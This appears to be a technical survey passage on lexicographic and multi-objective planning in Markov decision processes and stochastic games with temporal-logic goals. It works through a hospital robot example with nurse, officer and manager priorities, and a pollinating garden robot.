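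If every εᵢ is 0, this is exact lexicographic order. Suppose the hospital ranks the nurse first, the officer second and the manager third. As before, the nurse's probabilities are 0.90 for policy A, 0.60 for B and 0.95 for C. The officer's are 0.90, 0.60 and 0.30, and the manager's are 0.10, 0.60 and 0.50.

| Slack for the nurse | Slack for the officer | Left after the nurse's filter | Left after the officer's filter | Selected |
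|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | C | C | C |
| 0.10 | 0 | A, C | A | A |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | A, B, C | A, B | B |

The priority order is the same in every row, but the selected policy is different in each. In this example, the choice of policy depends as much on the slack as on the ranking.

With no slack, the officer and the manager have no influence on the choice, because the nurse's three probabilities all differ. Choosing C over A gives the nurse five more successful shifts in a hundred and the officer sixty fewer. Policies that differ in how they pursue the first objective will rarely tie on it exactly. Simulation also adds noise. With 10,000 simulated shifts per policy, the estimated difference between two policies near 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.003, so noise would often determine which policy ranks higher when their true values differ by 0.001.

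Exact ties do occur once the first objective is settled. After the robot delivers the medicine, the nurse's formula stays true whatever happens next, so all ways of finishing the shift tie for her. The robot then chooses among them according to the officer's wish. Policies also tie if they all satisfy a formula with certainty.

Slack has its own drawback. It is measured from the best available policy, so adding a policy can change the hospital's choice even if the new policy isn't chosen. Suppose the nurse's slack is 0.07, so the hospital chooses A. An engineer then proposes a policy D with probabilities of 1.00, 0.10 and 0. The nurse's filter now requires at least 0.93, which removes A. The officer prefers C to D, so the hospital switches from A to C.

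A threshold avoids this. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, study rankings in which all values above a fixed threshold count as equal. In their example, a traveller with slack accepts a trip up to 20 per cent slower than the fastest possible, while a traveller with a threshold wants to arrive within 30 minutes. With a threshold of 0.85 for the nurse, the agent selects A, whether or not D is available. But the designer has to know roughly which values are achievable. If the threshold is 0.99 and only A, B and C are available, none of them reaches it, so the agent goes back to the nurse's exact ranking and selects C.

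### Learning a ranked policy by trial and error

Skalse and colleagues give two families of learning algorithms. In the first, the agent estimates each action's return for each objective. In every state it keeps the actions within a tolerance τ of the best for the first objective, then filters these by the second objective, and so on.

Their proof that this converges to a lexicographically optimal policy requires τ to be smaller than the smallest difference between the values of any two actions. They point out that a designer generally cannot know this difference in advance. Read literally, the condition also excludes the ties that give lower objectives a role, because two equally good actions differ by 0 and τ must be positive. The condition makes sense only if it is restricted to pairs of actions with unequal values.

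The tolerance τ also differs from the slack in the definition because the agent can use it at every step. Skalse and colleagues prove that the total loss on each of the first two objectives is at most τ/(1 − γ) in the long run. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a tolerance of 0.001 limits the loss to 0.1. A tolerance of 0.01 limits it only to 1, which is no restriction on a satisfaction probability because a probability can't fall by more than 1.

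Methods in the second family adjust the policy's parameters directly. They improve the second objective while a penalty keeps the first near the level already reached, then handle the remaining objectives the same way, in order of priority.

In tests on random MDPs with 256 or 512 states, learning time grew more slowly than the number of objectives. Three further tests ranked safety above performance. On a grid with unsafe squares, one lexicographic learner was the safest method but never earned any reward for reaching the goal. At a simulated road junction, every method caused about as many collisions as a random agent, but the agents still improved at reaching their destination. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, though a car's designer might reasonably prefer a car that stops when it cannot learn to avoid collisions.

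### One reward for several ranked formulas

*Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Lexicographic Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2021) ranks formulas for agents that never stop. It extends the method for a single formula, in which each accepting transition of the automaton leads to a final state with a small probability 1 − ζ. With several formulas, this could end a robot's run just after it charges, before it has made any progress on a more important task. The extended method therefore adds one bit of memory per objective, which records whether that objective's automaton has taken an accepting transition since the last reset. The agent decides when to reset the bits. With probability 1 − ζ, a reset also ends the run and gives a reward that depends on which bits were set.

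The reward is a weighted sum with very unequal weights. Let p be the smallest non-zero difference between any two deterministic, memoryless policies in the product on any one objective. If each weight is at least 1 + 1/p times the next, a gain of p on one objective outweighs any loss on the objectives below it. These weights preserve the best policy, but not the whole ranking of policies.

If A, B and C were the only policies, p would be 0.05, the difference between A and C for the nurse. The factor would be 21 and the weights 441, 21 and 1. The totals are 425.75 for C, 415.90 for A and 277.80 for B, so C wins, as it should. With a factor of 10, the weights are 100, 10 and 1, and A beats C by 99.1 to 98.5. A factor that is too small therefore acts like unintended slack.

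Large weights also magnify the errors that ζ introduces. In this example, the error in each probability would have to stay below about 0.0001, which requires a ζ very close to 1, and that slows learning. The learner has no access to p, so it cannot calculate suitable values. Hahn and colleagues tuned the settings by hand and used a factor of 10 or 20 in every experiment with ranked objectives.

The best policy needs no memory beyond the automaton states and the extra bits. For a hospital robot that worked around the clock, three extra bits would turn 36 combinations of automaton states into 288. The largest ranked example, a drone that had to avoid restricted zones and then visit three waypoints, grew from 11,448 states to 732,672. Each run took less than four minutes. But as with a single formula, no fixed amount of training can guarantee a nearly optimal policy in every environment.

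Their grid experiments show how much the order can matter. A robot has to patrol numbered squares, avoid dangerous ones and visit a charger. Each move takes it one or two squares with equal probability, if there is room. The table gives the satisfaction probabilities of the learned policies.

| Grid | Order of priority | Patrol | Avoid danger | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | Patrol, danger, charger | 1 | 0 | 1 |
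| 4 × 4 | Danger, patrol, charger | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 × 5 | Patrol, danger, charger | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 × 7 | Patrol, danger, charger | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 × 7 | Danger, patrol, charger | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

On the smallest grid, whichever objective comes second fails completely, while the third succeeds because it conflicts with neither. With slightly more room, all three succeed. On the 4 × 7 grid, the robot can reach the charger only by risking dangerous squares. If avoiding danger comes first, the robot never charges. If patrolling comes first, it heads for the charger only after accidentally entering a dangerous square, because it has then already failed to avoid danger.

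### Ranked objectives against an opponent

An MDP assigns a probability to everything outside the agent's control. If the hospital has no reliable probabilities for how visitors move, it can treat them as an opponent and plan for the worst case. The model is then a stochastic game, with two players and some random events. In *Stochastic Games with Lexicographic Reachability-Safety Objectives*, Chatterjee, Katoen and colleagues (2020) solve such games when each objective is either to reach or to avoid a given set of states.

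Their algorithm solves the game for the first objective, deletes every action that is not optimal for it, and then solves the remaining game for the second. This simple version can fail. Suppose the nurse wants the medicine delivered eventually, and the only route to the patient carries some risk of breaking the officer's rule. Waiting in the corridor for another minute doesn't reduce the chance of an eventual delivery, so the algorithm keeps "wait" as an optimal action. Waiting also avoids the risk of breaking the officer's rule, so the second step selects it every time and the robot waits forever.

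Chatterjee and colleagues prevent this by requiring the robot to reach, with probability 1, a state in which it has either made the delivery or lost any chance of making it. They weight each of these states by the highest achievable probability of satisfying the second objective from there, and the robot maximises the expected weight.

The best strategy needs no randomness and has to remember only which objectives it has already satisfied or violated, which takes one bit per objective. The agent may have to pursue a less important objective before a more important one. In one example, the agent cannot leave the state that satisfies the most important objective, so it visits the second objective's target first.

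For a fixed number of objectives, deciding whether the player can guarantee a given list of probabilities is in NP ∩ coNP, the same complexity class as for a single objective. If the number of objectives is not fixed, the problem is PSPACE-hard, or at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The best known algorithm for this case is nondeterministic and takes exponential time even if all its guesses are correct.

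Ranking the objectives also makes these games easier because the result no longer depends on which player commits to a strategy first. Without a ranking, that order can matter, and in 2020 nobody knew whether any algorithm could solve unranked games with several targets to reach.

In their experiments, Chatterjee and colleagues also report how many actions per state remain after each filter, which gives a rough measure of how often ties occur.

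| Task | Objectives in order | Actions per state at the start | After the first filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through a town | Avoid an accident; reach the destination | 1.56 | 1.07 |
| Rescue on a 10 × 10 grid | Save a person; avoid damage to the robot | 2.52 | 1.01 |
| Evasion on a 20 × 20 grid | Avoid an observer; leave the grid; find an item | 2.13 | 1.51 |
| Dice game with 50 throws | Win; draw | 1.48 | 1.48 |

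In the rescue task, the first objective determines almost every action, so the robot's own safety has little influence. In the evasion task, the later objectives still affect which actions are chosen. That game had 1.4 million states and took 281 seconds to solve, compared with 172 seconds for solving its three objectives separately. The solver stops once its values change by less than 10⁻⁸ per iteration, so the results are approximate, and rounding errors may break a true tie or create a false one.

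*Stochastic games with lexicographic objectives* (Chatterjee, Katoen and colleagues, 2024) extends the work to all omega-regular objectives, but only for MDPs, which have no opponent. The best policies then need either randomness or finite memory, and an algorithm can decide in polynomial time what is achievable.

### Speed as a second objective

The nurse's formula gives the robot no reason to hurry. The hospital can fix this by ranking the objectives, maximising the probability of delivery first and minimising the delay second. In *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives*, Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) test this approach on a grid called Frozen Lake, where a robot has to reach a target without falling into a hole, and slips sideways on one move in five. A standard verification tool returned a policy that took 345 steps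 on average to reach the target, although other policies that were just as reliable took 34.

The delay is only meaningful for runs that reach the target, so the method minimises the expected number of steps given that the robot gets there. It first deletes all actions that no optimal policy for reaching the target would use. As in the stochastic games, the remaining actions may still allow the robot to wander forever, but here the second objective prevents this by itself because wandering adds steps.

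The second stage is easy because it reduces to an ordinary shortest-path problem with adjusted probabilities. Let V(s) be the highest probability of reaching the target from state s. Among successful runs of an optimal policy, an action that normally leads from s to s′ with probability P does so with probability P × V(s′)/V(s). A policy without memory can solve the resulting problem. The whole method needs two calls to existing software and runs in polynomial time.

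Busatto-Gaston and colleagues also consider a robot that first maximises its chance of staying safe forever and then its average reward on safe runs. Here a policy maximises the chance of safety exactly when it uses only the actions kept after the first stage, because delaying cannot make the agent unsafe. Kazemi and colleagues similarly rank an average reward below a formula, and their method learns without a model of the environment. In another example, which Hahn and colleagues give for their omega-regular reward machines, an office robot must deliver both mail and coffee, and a lower-ranked reward encourages it to fetch the mail first so that the coffee stays hot.

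### Why thresholds defeat the usual recursion

Most learning algorithms for a single reward use the Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. This works because the best action in the next state doesn't depend on how the agent reached it.

When the higher-priority objective only has to meet a threshold, the best action in a state can depend on what happened earlier. Suppose a robot has 30 minutes to reach a patient and, if time allows, prefers a quiet route that takes 20 minutes from the lobby to a busy one that takes 10. It can take the quiet route if it reaches the lobby after 8 minutes, but must take the busy one if it arrives after 15. The lobby is the same state in both cases, so one stored value per action cannot give the right answer for both. Adding the elapsed time to the state solves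 this particular problem.

A threshold on an expected value causes a further difficulty. Suppose a robot needs an overall success probability of 0.85 and is equally likely to start in the east or the west wing. A policy that achieves 0.70 in one wing and 1.00 in the other meets the threshold, but an algorithm that required 0.85 in every state would reject it. The success probability the robot needs in one wing depends on what it achieves in the other, whereas the Bellman equation treats each state separately.

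Tercan and Prabhu examine a family of algorithms that apply thresholds or slack inside the recursion anyway. Earlier work had found that these algorithms fail when the first objective gives rewards along the way, because they ignore rewards already received. Tercan and Prabhu found another common case of failure, which they show with a maze where the first objective is to reach a goal and the second is to avoid bad tiles.

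Suppose the goal gives a reward of 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the threshold is 1. Only the final move into the goal has a value of 1, so the agent is below the threshold everywhere else. There it ignores the second objective and takes the shortest route, even if that route crosses bad tiles. Without discounting, every action that leaves the goal reachable has a value of 1, so the agent has no reason to arrive.

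A slack large enough to allow a detour can also allow the agent to stop short of the goal forever. Suppose the direct route takes two moves and crosses a bad tile, while a detour around the tile takes four. At the start, the direct route is worth 0.9 and the detour 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, so the agent needs a slack of at least 0.17 to choose the detour. Next to the goal, entering is worth 1 and standing still is worth 0.9, because the recursion values standing still as if the agent will enter on the next move. A slack of 0.17 therefore allows the agent to stand still, and it can make the same choice at every later step.

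Tercan and Prabhu propose adjusting the policy's parameters directly, without learning values for each state. At every update, their algorithm finds the most important objective that is still below its threshold and calculates the direction that improves it fastest. It then changes this direction so that it also points at least slightly towards improving each more important objective. This margin is needed because a finite step in a direction that is neutral for an objective can still make that objective worse.

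They prove that small enough steps never harm the more important objectives. The proof covers only smooth, concave functions, and a policy's return is usually not a concave function of its parameters. In one maze, 7 of 10 training runs found a policy that succeeded in 90 per cent of episodes, but only 4 of 10 did in a maze of the kind where the older algorithms fail. The method also learned a task with six objectives in which an older algorithm failed, but only with a well-chosen setting for how far to bend the direction.

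Tercan and Prabhu also mention the less direct method of adding the thresholds one at a time, in order of importance, until no policy can meet them all. Each step is a standard constrained problem. If the hospital has a model of the environment and fixed-length shifts, it can solve each problem by linear programming over the product. The same approach handles slack on whole policies.

### Writing the ranking into the formula

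The methods described so far keep the ranking separate from the formulas. *Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives* (Li, Rahmani and Fu, 2023) puts the ranking in the formulas by adding two operators to LTLf. Ordered disjunction, φ ×⃗ ψ, means "φ if possible, and otherwise ψ". Prioritised conjunction, φ & ψ, requires both parts and gives φ priority when each can be satisfied to different degrees.

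Every trace that satisfies such a formula has a degree, with 1 the best. The number of possible degrees, called the optionality, is 1 for an ordinary LTLf formula. Ordered disjunction adds the optionalities of its two parts, and prioritised conjunction multiplies them. If a trace satisfies φ to degree i and ψ to degree j, it satisfies φ & ψ to degree

(i − 1) × opt(ψ) + j.

A trace of degree k has a dissatisfaction score of k/(opt + 1), and a trace that doesn't satisfy the formula at all has a score of 1. A weighted automaton calculates the degree at the end of the run, and an ordinary planner minimises the expected score in the product. Each step takes polynomial time in the size of its input, except for the usual translation of LTLf into automata. Planning took at most 0.1 seconds on 8 × 8 grids.

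The nurse's earlier preference for the bedside over the ward desk, and the desk over no delivery, becomes the single formula "eventually at the bedside" ×⃗ "eventually at the desk". The three outcomes have scores of 1/3, 2/3 and 1. These equal steps amount to giving the desk a graded truth value of 0.5, so the numbers come from the language, although the nurse provided only a ranking.

If the hospital joins its three ordinary formulas with prioritised conjunction (&), the result is as strict as plain "and", because each formula has only one degree. Something similar happened in a test by Li and colleagues. An extra hole made the lower-ranked part of a formula impossible from one corner of the grid, so the whole formula had a value of zero there, regardless of what the robot could still do for the higher-ranked part.

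Writing each wish as φ ×⃗ true solves this by making the wish optional. The hospital's formula then has eight degrees. Minimising the expected degree is equivalent to the earlier scheme of 4, 2 and 1 points for fulfilled wishes, so the robot follows A. If the hospital wants to apply strict priority to the probabilities themselves, which selects C, it needs one of the other methods.

### Ranking rules and ranking people

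A priority order can rank kinds of rule, as in "safety before convenience", or people, as in "the nurse before the manager". The algorithms treat both alike, but they are hard to justify in the same way. If the hospital ranks people, with the nurse first, her most trivial wish comes before the officer's most serious one. For example, a request that the robot always park facing the window would take priority over infection control. Exact priority makes her a dictator in the sense of Arrow's theorem, because her strict preferences always prevail.

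Ranking wishes by what is at stake avoids this. The hospital could put physical harm to anyone first, delays second and wear on equipment third. The missed dose and the infected ward would then share the top level, so the hospital would need another method, such as weights, to settle conflicts between them. Rulebooks for autonomous vehicles similarly order rules by priority, though they may leave some pairs unranked. Each rule has a measure of how badly a trajectory breaks it. A rule against hitting pedestrians might come above one against crossing a lane marking, with passenger comfort below both.

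Even a sensible ranking of rules can be too strict without slack or thresholds. If a parked car never causes an accident, giving safety exact priority keeps the car parked. Similarly, when avoiding danger came first for the robot on the 4 × 4 grid, its chance of completing the patrol fell to zero.

When the ranking is of people, the same strictness may leave those at the bottom with nothing, however much they stand to lose. They may also lose through decisions that don't concern them. On the 4 × 7 grid, if someone cared only about charging, swapping the two objectives ranked above theirs would reduce their probability of success from 0.25 to 0.

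One reply is that ranking doses above charging means no amount of charging can justify a missed dose, and that the hospital should have used weights if it thought otherwise. This reply is convincing when the lower objective is minor, but a person's low rank does not make all their interests minor.

Another response is to add slack, but this mainly helps whoever comes next in the order. When the nurse's slack rises from 0 to 0.10, the officer's probability rises from 0.30 to 0.90, while the manager's falls from 0.50 to 0.10. The manager benefits only if the officer has slack too.

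A more reliable protection is to set a minimum for everyone and apply the ranking only to policies that meet it. With a minimum probability of 0.3 for each person, B and C qualify, and C ranks higher because the nurse has priority. With a minimum of 0.5, only B qualifies. With a minimum of 0.7, none of the three policies qualifies, nor does any random mixture of them, so the hospital has to decide whose minimum to give up.

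## Computing the available trade-offs

A hospital that sets a minimum probability for each person has to know which minimums the robot can meet. The example has only three policies, but a real robot has far too many to compare one by one. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) gives an algorithm that takes a list of formulas and a minimum probability for each. Without needing weights or priorities first, the algorithm decides whether any policy meets all the minimums and constructs one if it exists.

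### Mixing policies

In the first example, an agent chooses once among three actions. The table gives the probability that each action leads to each of two targets.

| Action | First target | Second target |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.6 | 0 |
| a₂ | 0 | 0.8 |
| a₃ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The agent can also choose between actions at random. If it takes a₃ with probability 0.6 and a₂ with probability 0.4, it reaches the first target with probability 0.30 and the second with probability 0.62. Any mixture of achievable results is also achievable, so these results form a convex set. The Pareto front is the part of the set's boundary that Pareto-optimal policies reach. In this example, the front runs in straight lines from (0.6, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 0.8).

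The earlier coin toss between A and B, which gave probabilities of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.35, was such a mixture. Mixing can also meet minimums that no single policy meets. Suppose the nurse, the officer and the manager ask for at least 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. A falls below the manager's minimum, B below the nurse's and C below the officer's. But if the hospital picks one of the three policies with equal chance before each shift, the probabilities are about 0.82, 0.60 and 0.40.

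### From formulas to a linear program

The algorithm first builds the product of the environment and the automata for all the formulas. For agents that never stop, it then finds, for each set of formulas, the product states from which the agent can satisfy the whole set with probability 1. In those states it adds an action that ends the run and counts that set as satisfied. The remaining problem is to reach certain final states with high enough probabilities. A hospital shift ends by itself, so the algorithm doesn't need to add these actions for it.

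The algorithm solves the remaining problem by linear programming, which finds numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities. The unknowns are y(s, a), the expected number of times that the agent takes action a in product state s. For every state that is not final, expected departures minus expected arrivals must equal α(s), the probability of starting there:

Σₐ y(s, a) − Σₛ′,ₐ′ P(s | s′, a′) y(s′, a′) = α(s).

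A run enters a final state at most once, so a stakeholder's satisfaction probability equals the expected number of arrivals in final states where their wish holds. This is a linear function of the unknowns, so each minimum adds one linear inequality. If a solution exists, the agent can follow it by taking action a in state s with probability y(s, a) divided by the sum of y(s, a′) over all actions a′.

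In the example with three actions, the unknowns y₁, y₂ and y₃ must add up to 1. Minimums of 0.3 and 0.6 require 0.6y₁ + 0.5y₃ ≥ 0.3 and 0.8y₂ + 0.5y₃ ≥ 0.6. One solution is y₁ = 0, y₂ = 0.4 and y₃ = 0.6, the mixture described above.

Without discounting, some of these expected numbers would be infinite if the agent looped forever. Etessami and colleagues therefore delete every state that cannot reach a final state, and prove that it is enough to consider policies that always have some chance of reaching one.

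### When the agent needs randomness and memory

*Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling (extended version)* (2025) describes the front as the convex hull of finitely many corner points, each achieved by a deterministic, memoryless policy. Points between the corners generally require a randomized policy.

With infinite traces, the agent may also need memory beyond the states of the automata. Suppose a robot patrols the east wing of a hospital and can leave at any time through a one-way door to the west wing. One person wants it to patrol the east wing forever, another wants it to patrol the west wing forever, and the hospital wants to give each of them some chance of getting their wish. A memoryless policy that uses the door with a probability of 1 per cent on each round is certain to use it eventually, which leaves the first person no chance, and one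 that never uses it leaves the second person no chance. The robot has to toss a coin once and remember the result. Etessami and colleagues use an example with this structure, and note that a finite amount of memory is always enough.

If the hospital wants to know only which wishes can be made certain and which can only be made possible, the algorithm can search the graph of possible transitions instead of solving a linear program. The resulting policy may still need randomness and memory.

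### The cost of computing the front

Checking one list of minimums takes polynomial time in the size of the environment. The time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formulas, which is no worse than the worst case for a single LTL formula. With 100 locations and five actions, the three hospital wishes produce at most 3,600 × 5 = 18,000 unknowns. Ten stakeholders with four-state machines would produce as many as 524 million.

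Computing the whole front exactly can be much harder. Etessami and colleagues construct models with only two objectives in which the number of corners grows faster than any polynomial in the number of states. They therefore approximate the front to within a chosen error ε. For every achievable list of probabilities, the approximation contains a list that is at least as good once all its entries are multiplied by 1 + ε. With ε = 0.05, if some policy gives the nurse a probability of 0.84, the approximation includes one that gives her at least 0.80 and lowers no one else's probability by more than the same factor. For a fixed set of formulas, computing the approximation takes time polynomial in the size of the model and in 1/ε.

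A planner can build the approximation by maximising one weighted sum after another. *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking* (2012) does this with value iteration, which repeatedly updates the estimated value of each state. Each choice of weights produces a point on the front and an upper limit, because no achievable point can have a higher weighted sum under those weights. The points found so far bound the front from below and the limits bound it from above, so the planner can stop when the gap is small enough.

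Suppose that A, B, C and their mixtures are the only policies. With equal weights, A has the highest total, 1.90, so the robot cannot give all three people 0.65, which would total 1.95. With weights of 36 for the nurse, 29 for the officer and 39 for the manager, all three policies score 62.4. These weights add up to 104, so no policy can give everyone more than 62.4/104 = 0.6. This is why the hospital could not find a policy that gave each person at least 0.7.

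The equal mixture of A, B and C is optimal only under these weights or multiples of them, and every other mixture of the three is then optimal too. The hospital therefore cannot select the equal mixture by choosing the weights in a weighted sum. It can do so by setting minimums and solving the linear program.

If the minimums can't all be met, a planner can look for the closest achievable point. *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026) credits Robinson and Su with a method for this. For a target of 0.7 for everyone, the closest point in the example is about (0.61, 0.61, 0.59), which the robot reaches by following B in 98 per cent of shifts and A in the rest. Measuring closeness by ordinary distance is a kind of aggregation rule, because it treats equal shortfalls as equally bad whoever suffers them.

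Luo and Pappas (2026) study problems with long-run average costs in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*. They prove that the policies at neighbouring corners of the Pareto front differ in exactly one state, and they give a formula for the mixing probability at each point between two corners. For a problem in which a sensor reports to a remote receiver, they obtain the exact front without solving any MDP.

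### Preferences that leave some outcomes unranked

So far, each hospital stakeholder has had one wish, which a shift either fulfils or does not. People with several goals may be unable to rank every outcome. Kulkarni and Fu (2022), in *Opportunistic Qualitative Planning in Stochastic Systems with Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives*, give two reasons. A person may find two outcomes impossible to compare, such as sacrificing passengers and sacrificing pedestrians, or there may be too many pairs of outcomes to ask about. Ten goals, for example, can be fulfilled in 1,024 combinations, which form more than half a million pairs.

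Incomparability differs from indifference. Someone indifferent between two outcomes will prefer a slightly improved version of the first to the second, but someone who cannot compare the two may still be unable to after the improvement.

Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2024), in *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments*, show how to plan with such gaps. In their example, Bob has a small robot that pollinates his tulips, daisies and orchids. Tulips have the shortest life, so he distinguishes four outcomes:

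- p₁: the robot pollinates tulips first and then at least one other type.
- p₂: it pollinates two types, starting with daisies or orchids.
- p₃: it pollinates only tulips.
- p₄: it pollinates only daisies, only orchids or nothing.

Bob likes outcome p₁ best and p₄ least, but he does not rank p₂ against p₃. A separate LTLf formula describes each outcome. The software combines the automata for the four formulas into a preference automaton. In place of accepting states, this automaton has groups of states and a record of which groups are better than others. A run that pollinates tulips and then daisies ends in the group for p₁, while one that pollinates orchids and then daisies ends in the group for p₂, so Bob prefers the first run.

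### Three ways to compare policies

The automaton compares single runs, but a policy produces a probability distribution over outcomes. Rahmani and colleagues use three rules from earlier mathematical work to compare these distributions. Each rule selects certain events, and one policy dominates another if it makes all of these events at least as likely and at least one of them more likely.

The weak order uses the event "x or something better" for every outcome x. The weak* order uses the event "neither x nor anything worse than x". The strong order uses every set of outcomes that includes, along with each member, everything better than it. If a person ranks all outcomes, the three orders agree. For Bob, they use different events:

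| Order | Events whose probabilities matter |
|---|---|
| Weak | p₁; p₁ or p₂; p₁ or p₃ |
| Weak* | p₁ or p₂; p₁ or p₃; anything except p₄ |
| Strong | All four of the events above |

The orders can even contradict one another. The next table applies two distributions from the paper to Bob's outcomes. Policy X leads to p₂ with probability 0.5, p₃ with 0.3 and p₄ with 0.2. Policy Y leads to p₁ with probability 0.3, p₂ with 0.2 and p₄ with 0.5.

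| Event | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 0 | 0.3 |
| p₁ or p₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| p₁ or p₃ | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Anything except p₄ | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The weak order ranks Y above X because Y has a chance of the best outcome, while the weak* order ranks X above Y because X is more likely to avoid the worst one. The strong order leaves them unranked.

Utilities help explain the disagreement. Suppose p₁ is worth 1 to Bob, p₄ is worth 0, and p₂ and p₃ are worth u and v. The expected utility of X minus that of Y is then 0.3(u + v − 1), so X is better if u + v > 1 and Y is better if u + v < 1. The strong order ranks one policy above another only if no utilities that fit Bob's ranking give the other a higher expected utility. The weak order requires this only for utilities with u + v ≤ 1, and the weak* order only for those with u + v ≥ 1. Bob has said nothing about u + v, so the strong order is the only one that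 adds no assumption to his ranking.

### The robot in the garden

To find a policy that no other dominates, Rahmani and colleagues pair the environment with the preference automaton. For each event in the chosen order, they set the objective of ending the run in the corresponding group or groups of states. They prove that every Pareto-optimal policy for these objectives is undominated in that order, so existing methods for computing the Pareto front also work for incomplete preferences.

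In the case study, the robot can fly for 12 steps. It cannot pollinate in the rain and has to hide when a bird enters its cell. The model has 10,460 states, and the product has 36,649. Rahmani and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of weights for each order and computed an optimal policy for each set. None of the sampled policies dominated another.

The undominated policies differ widely. An earlier version of the study, *Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals* (Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu, 2022), reports one policy that is certain to achieve p₂ and another that achieves p₃ in 74 per cent of runs and p₁ in 24 per cent. No reported policy achieves p₁ in more than about 24 per cent of runs, even when p₁ has most of the weight. Achieving p₁ takes at least 12 steps, so a single delay rules it out.

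The 2024 paper compares the three orders by giving their objectives equal weights. In the noisy version of the task, the robot moves to the intended cell with probability 0.7.

| Movement | Order | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | All three | 0.241 | 0.053 | 0.699 | 0.007 |
| Noisy | Weak | 0.008 | 0.821 | 0.120 | 0.051 |
| Noisy | Strong | 0.002 | 0.931 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Noisy | Weak* | 0.000 | 0.953 | 0.007 | 0.040 |

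When its movement is exact, the robot heads for the tulips, which it can usually reach, and sometimes has time for another type afterwards. Noise makes the tulips much harder to reach, so the robot mostly settles for p₂.

The orders give different results in the noisy task partly because the events are weighted equally. An outcome's value is the sum of the weights of the events that include it. If values are scaled so that p₁ is 1 and p₄ is 0, then p₂ and p₃ are each 1/3 under the weak order, 1/2 under the strong order and 2/3 under the weak* order. The higher the value of p₂ and p₃, the less reason the robot has to take risks for p₁. Under the strong order, a designer could choose weights that reproduce any of these valuations.

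Kulkarni and Fu avoid comparing probabilities in such detail. Their robot starts from an outcome it can already secure and looks for chances to improve on it. One kind of strategy gives it some chance of a better outcome, and another guarantees one.

### One partial order for several people

The partial order in this method need not come from one person. Suppose the hospital ranks one result of a shift above another only if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. With three wishes, a shift can end in eight ways, from no wish fulfilled to all three. The stakeholders agree on 19 of the 28 pairs of results. The other nine, such as fulfilling only the nurse's wish or only the officer's, are left unranked, just as Bob leaves p₂ and p₃ unranked. Conversely, Rahmani and colleagues cite a theorem that any partial order on a finite set consists of the comparisons on which some collection of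 complete rankings agrees, so Bob's preferences have the same form as a committee's.

The hospital would have to write the eight results as separate formulas, such as "the nurse's and the officer's wishes hold and the manager's does not". If it entered only the three wishes, as incomparable goals, the paper's definition would rank a shift that fulfils only the nurse's wish above one that fulfils both hers and the officer's. Under that definition, one trace is at least as good as another if each of the best goals it satisfies is at least as good as some best goal the other satisfies. The shift that fulfils only the nurse's wish passes this test because the other shift fulfils her wish too. The shift that fulfils both wishes fails it because the officer's goal is incomparable with the nurse's, which is the only goal the other shift satisfies. This problem does not affect the garden, because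 Bob's four outcomes exclude one another.

For each possible group in the hospital example, the weak order compares the probability that everyone in the group gets their wish, and the weak* order compares the probability that at least one person does. With three people, each of these orders has seven objectives and the strong order has 18. With five people, the strong order has 7,579.

The choice of order can settle a question of fairness without anyone discussing it. For example, the two earlier coin tosses give the nurse and the manager the same chance of being served, but one toss serves exactly one of them and the other serves both or neither. The weak order ranks "both or neither" higher because it sometimes fulfils both wishes. The weak* order ranks serving exactly one person higher because somebody always benefits. The strong order does not rank the two policies.

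All three orders leave A, B and C unranked because each includes the three individual probabilities among its objectives. The hospital still has to choose a point on the front, by weights, priorities or some other rule. Like the satisfaction probabilities, the partial order leaves out how much each person cares.

### Games between players with incomplete preferences

*Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives* (Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu, 2025) studies stochastic games between two players with directly opposed preferences. Whenever one player prefers one goal to another, the other player has the reverse preference, and both leave the same pairs of goals unranked. The paper's solution concept, non-dominated almost-sure winning, is meant to give a player the best worst-case outcome against any opponent.

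To compute such a strategy, the algorithm first ranks the outcomes. Outcomes that no other outcome beats get rank 0, outcomes beaten only by those of rank 0 get rank 1, and so on. In Bob's garden, p₁ has rank 0, p₂ and p₃ have rank 1, and p₄ has rank 2. The algorithm then finds the lowest rank k for which the player can reach an outcome of rank k or better with probability 1, whatever the opponent does. Its running time grows quadratically with the size of the game and linearly with the number of ranks.

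In their example, a delivery drone has ten rounds to deliver up to three packages on a 5 × 5 grid while a hostile drone tries to stop it. The delivery drone prefers delivering package 1 to delivering only package 2 or only package 3. It also prefers delivering both 2 and 3 to only one of them, but does not rank that pair against package 1. From some starting cells it can guarantee an outcome of rank 0, and from others the hostile drone can prevent every delivery. An operator could use this to decide where to launch the delivery drone.

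Kulkarni and colleagues also state that if both players use such strategies, the result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can improve their own worst case by changing strategy alone. The proof relies on a lemma that the two players' ranks add up to the same number for every outcome. The lemma is false for some incomplete preferences, so the proof does not cover them. For example, suppose the first player prefers x to y and y to z, and cannot compare a fourth outcome, w, with any of them. The two players' ranks add up to 2 for each of x, y and z, but w has rank 0 for both players.

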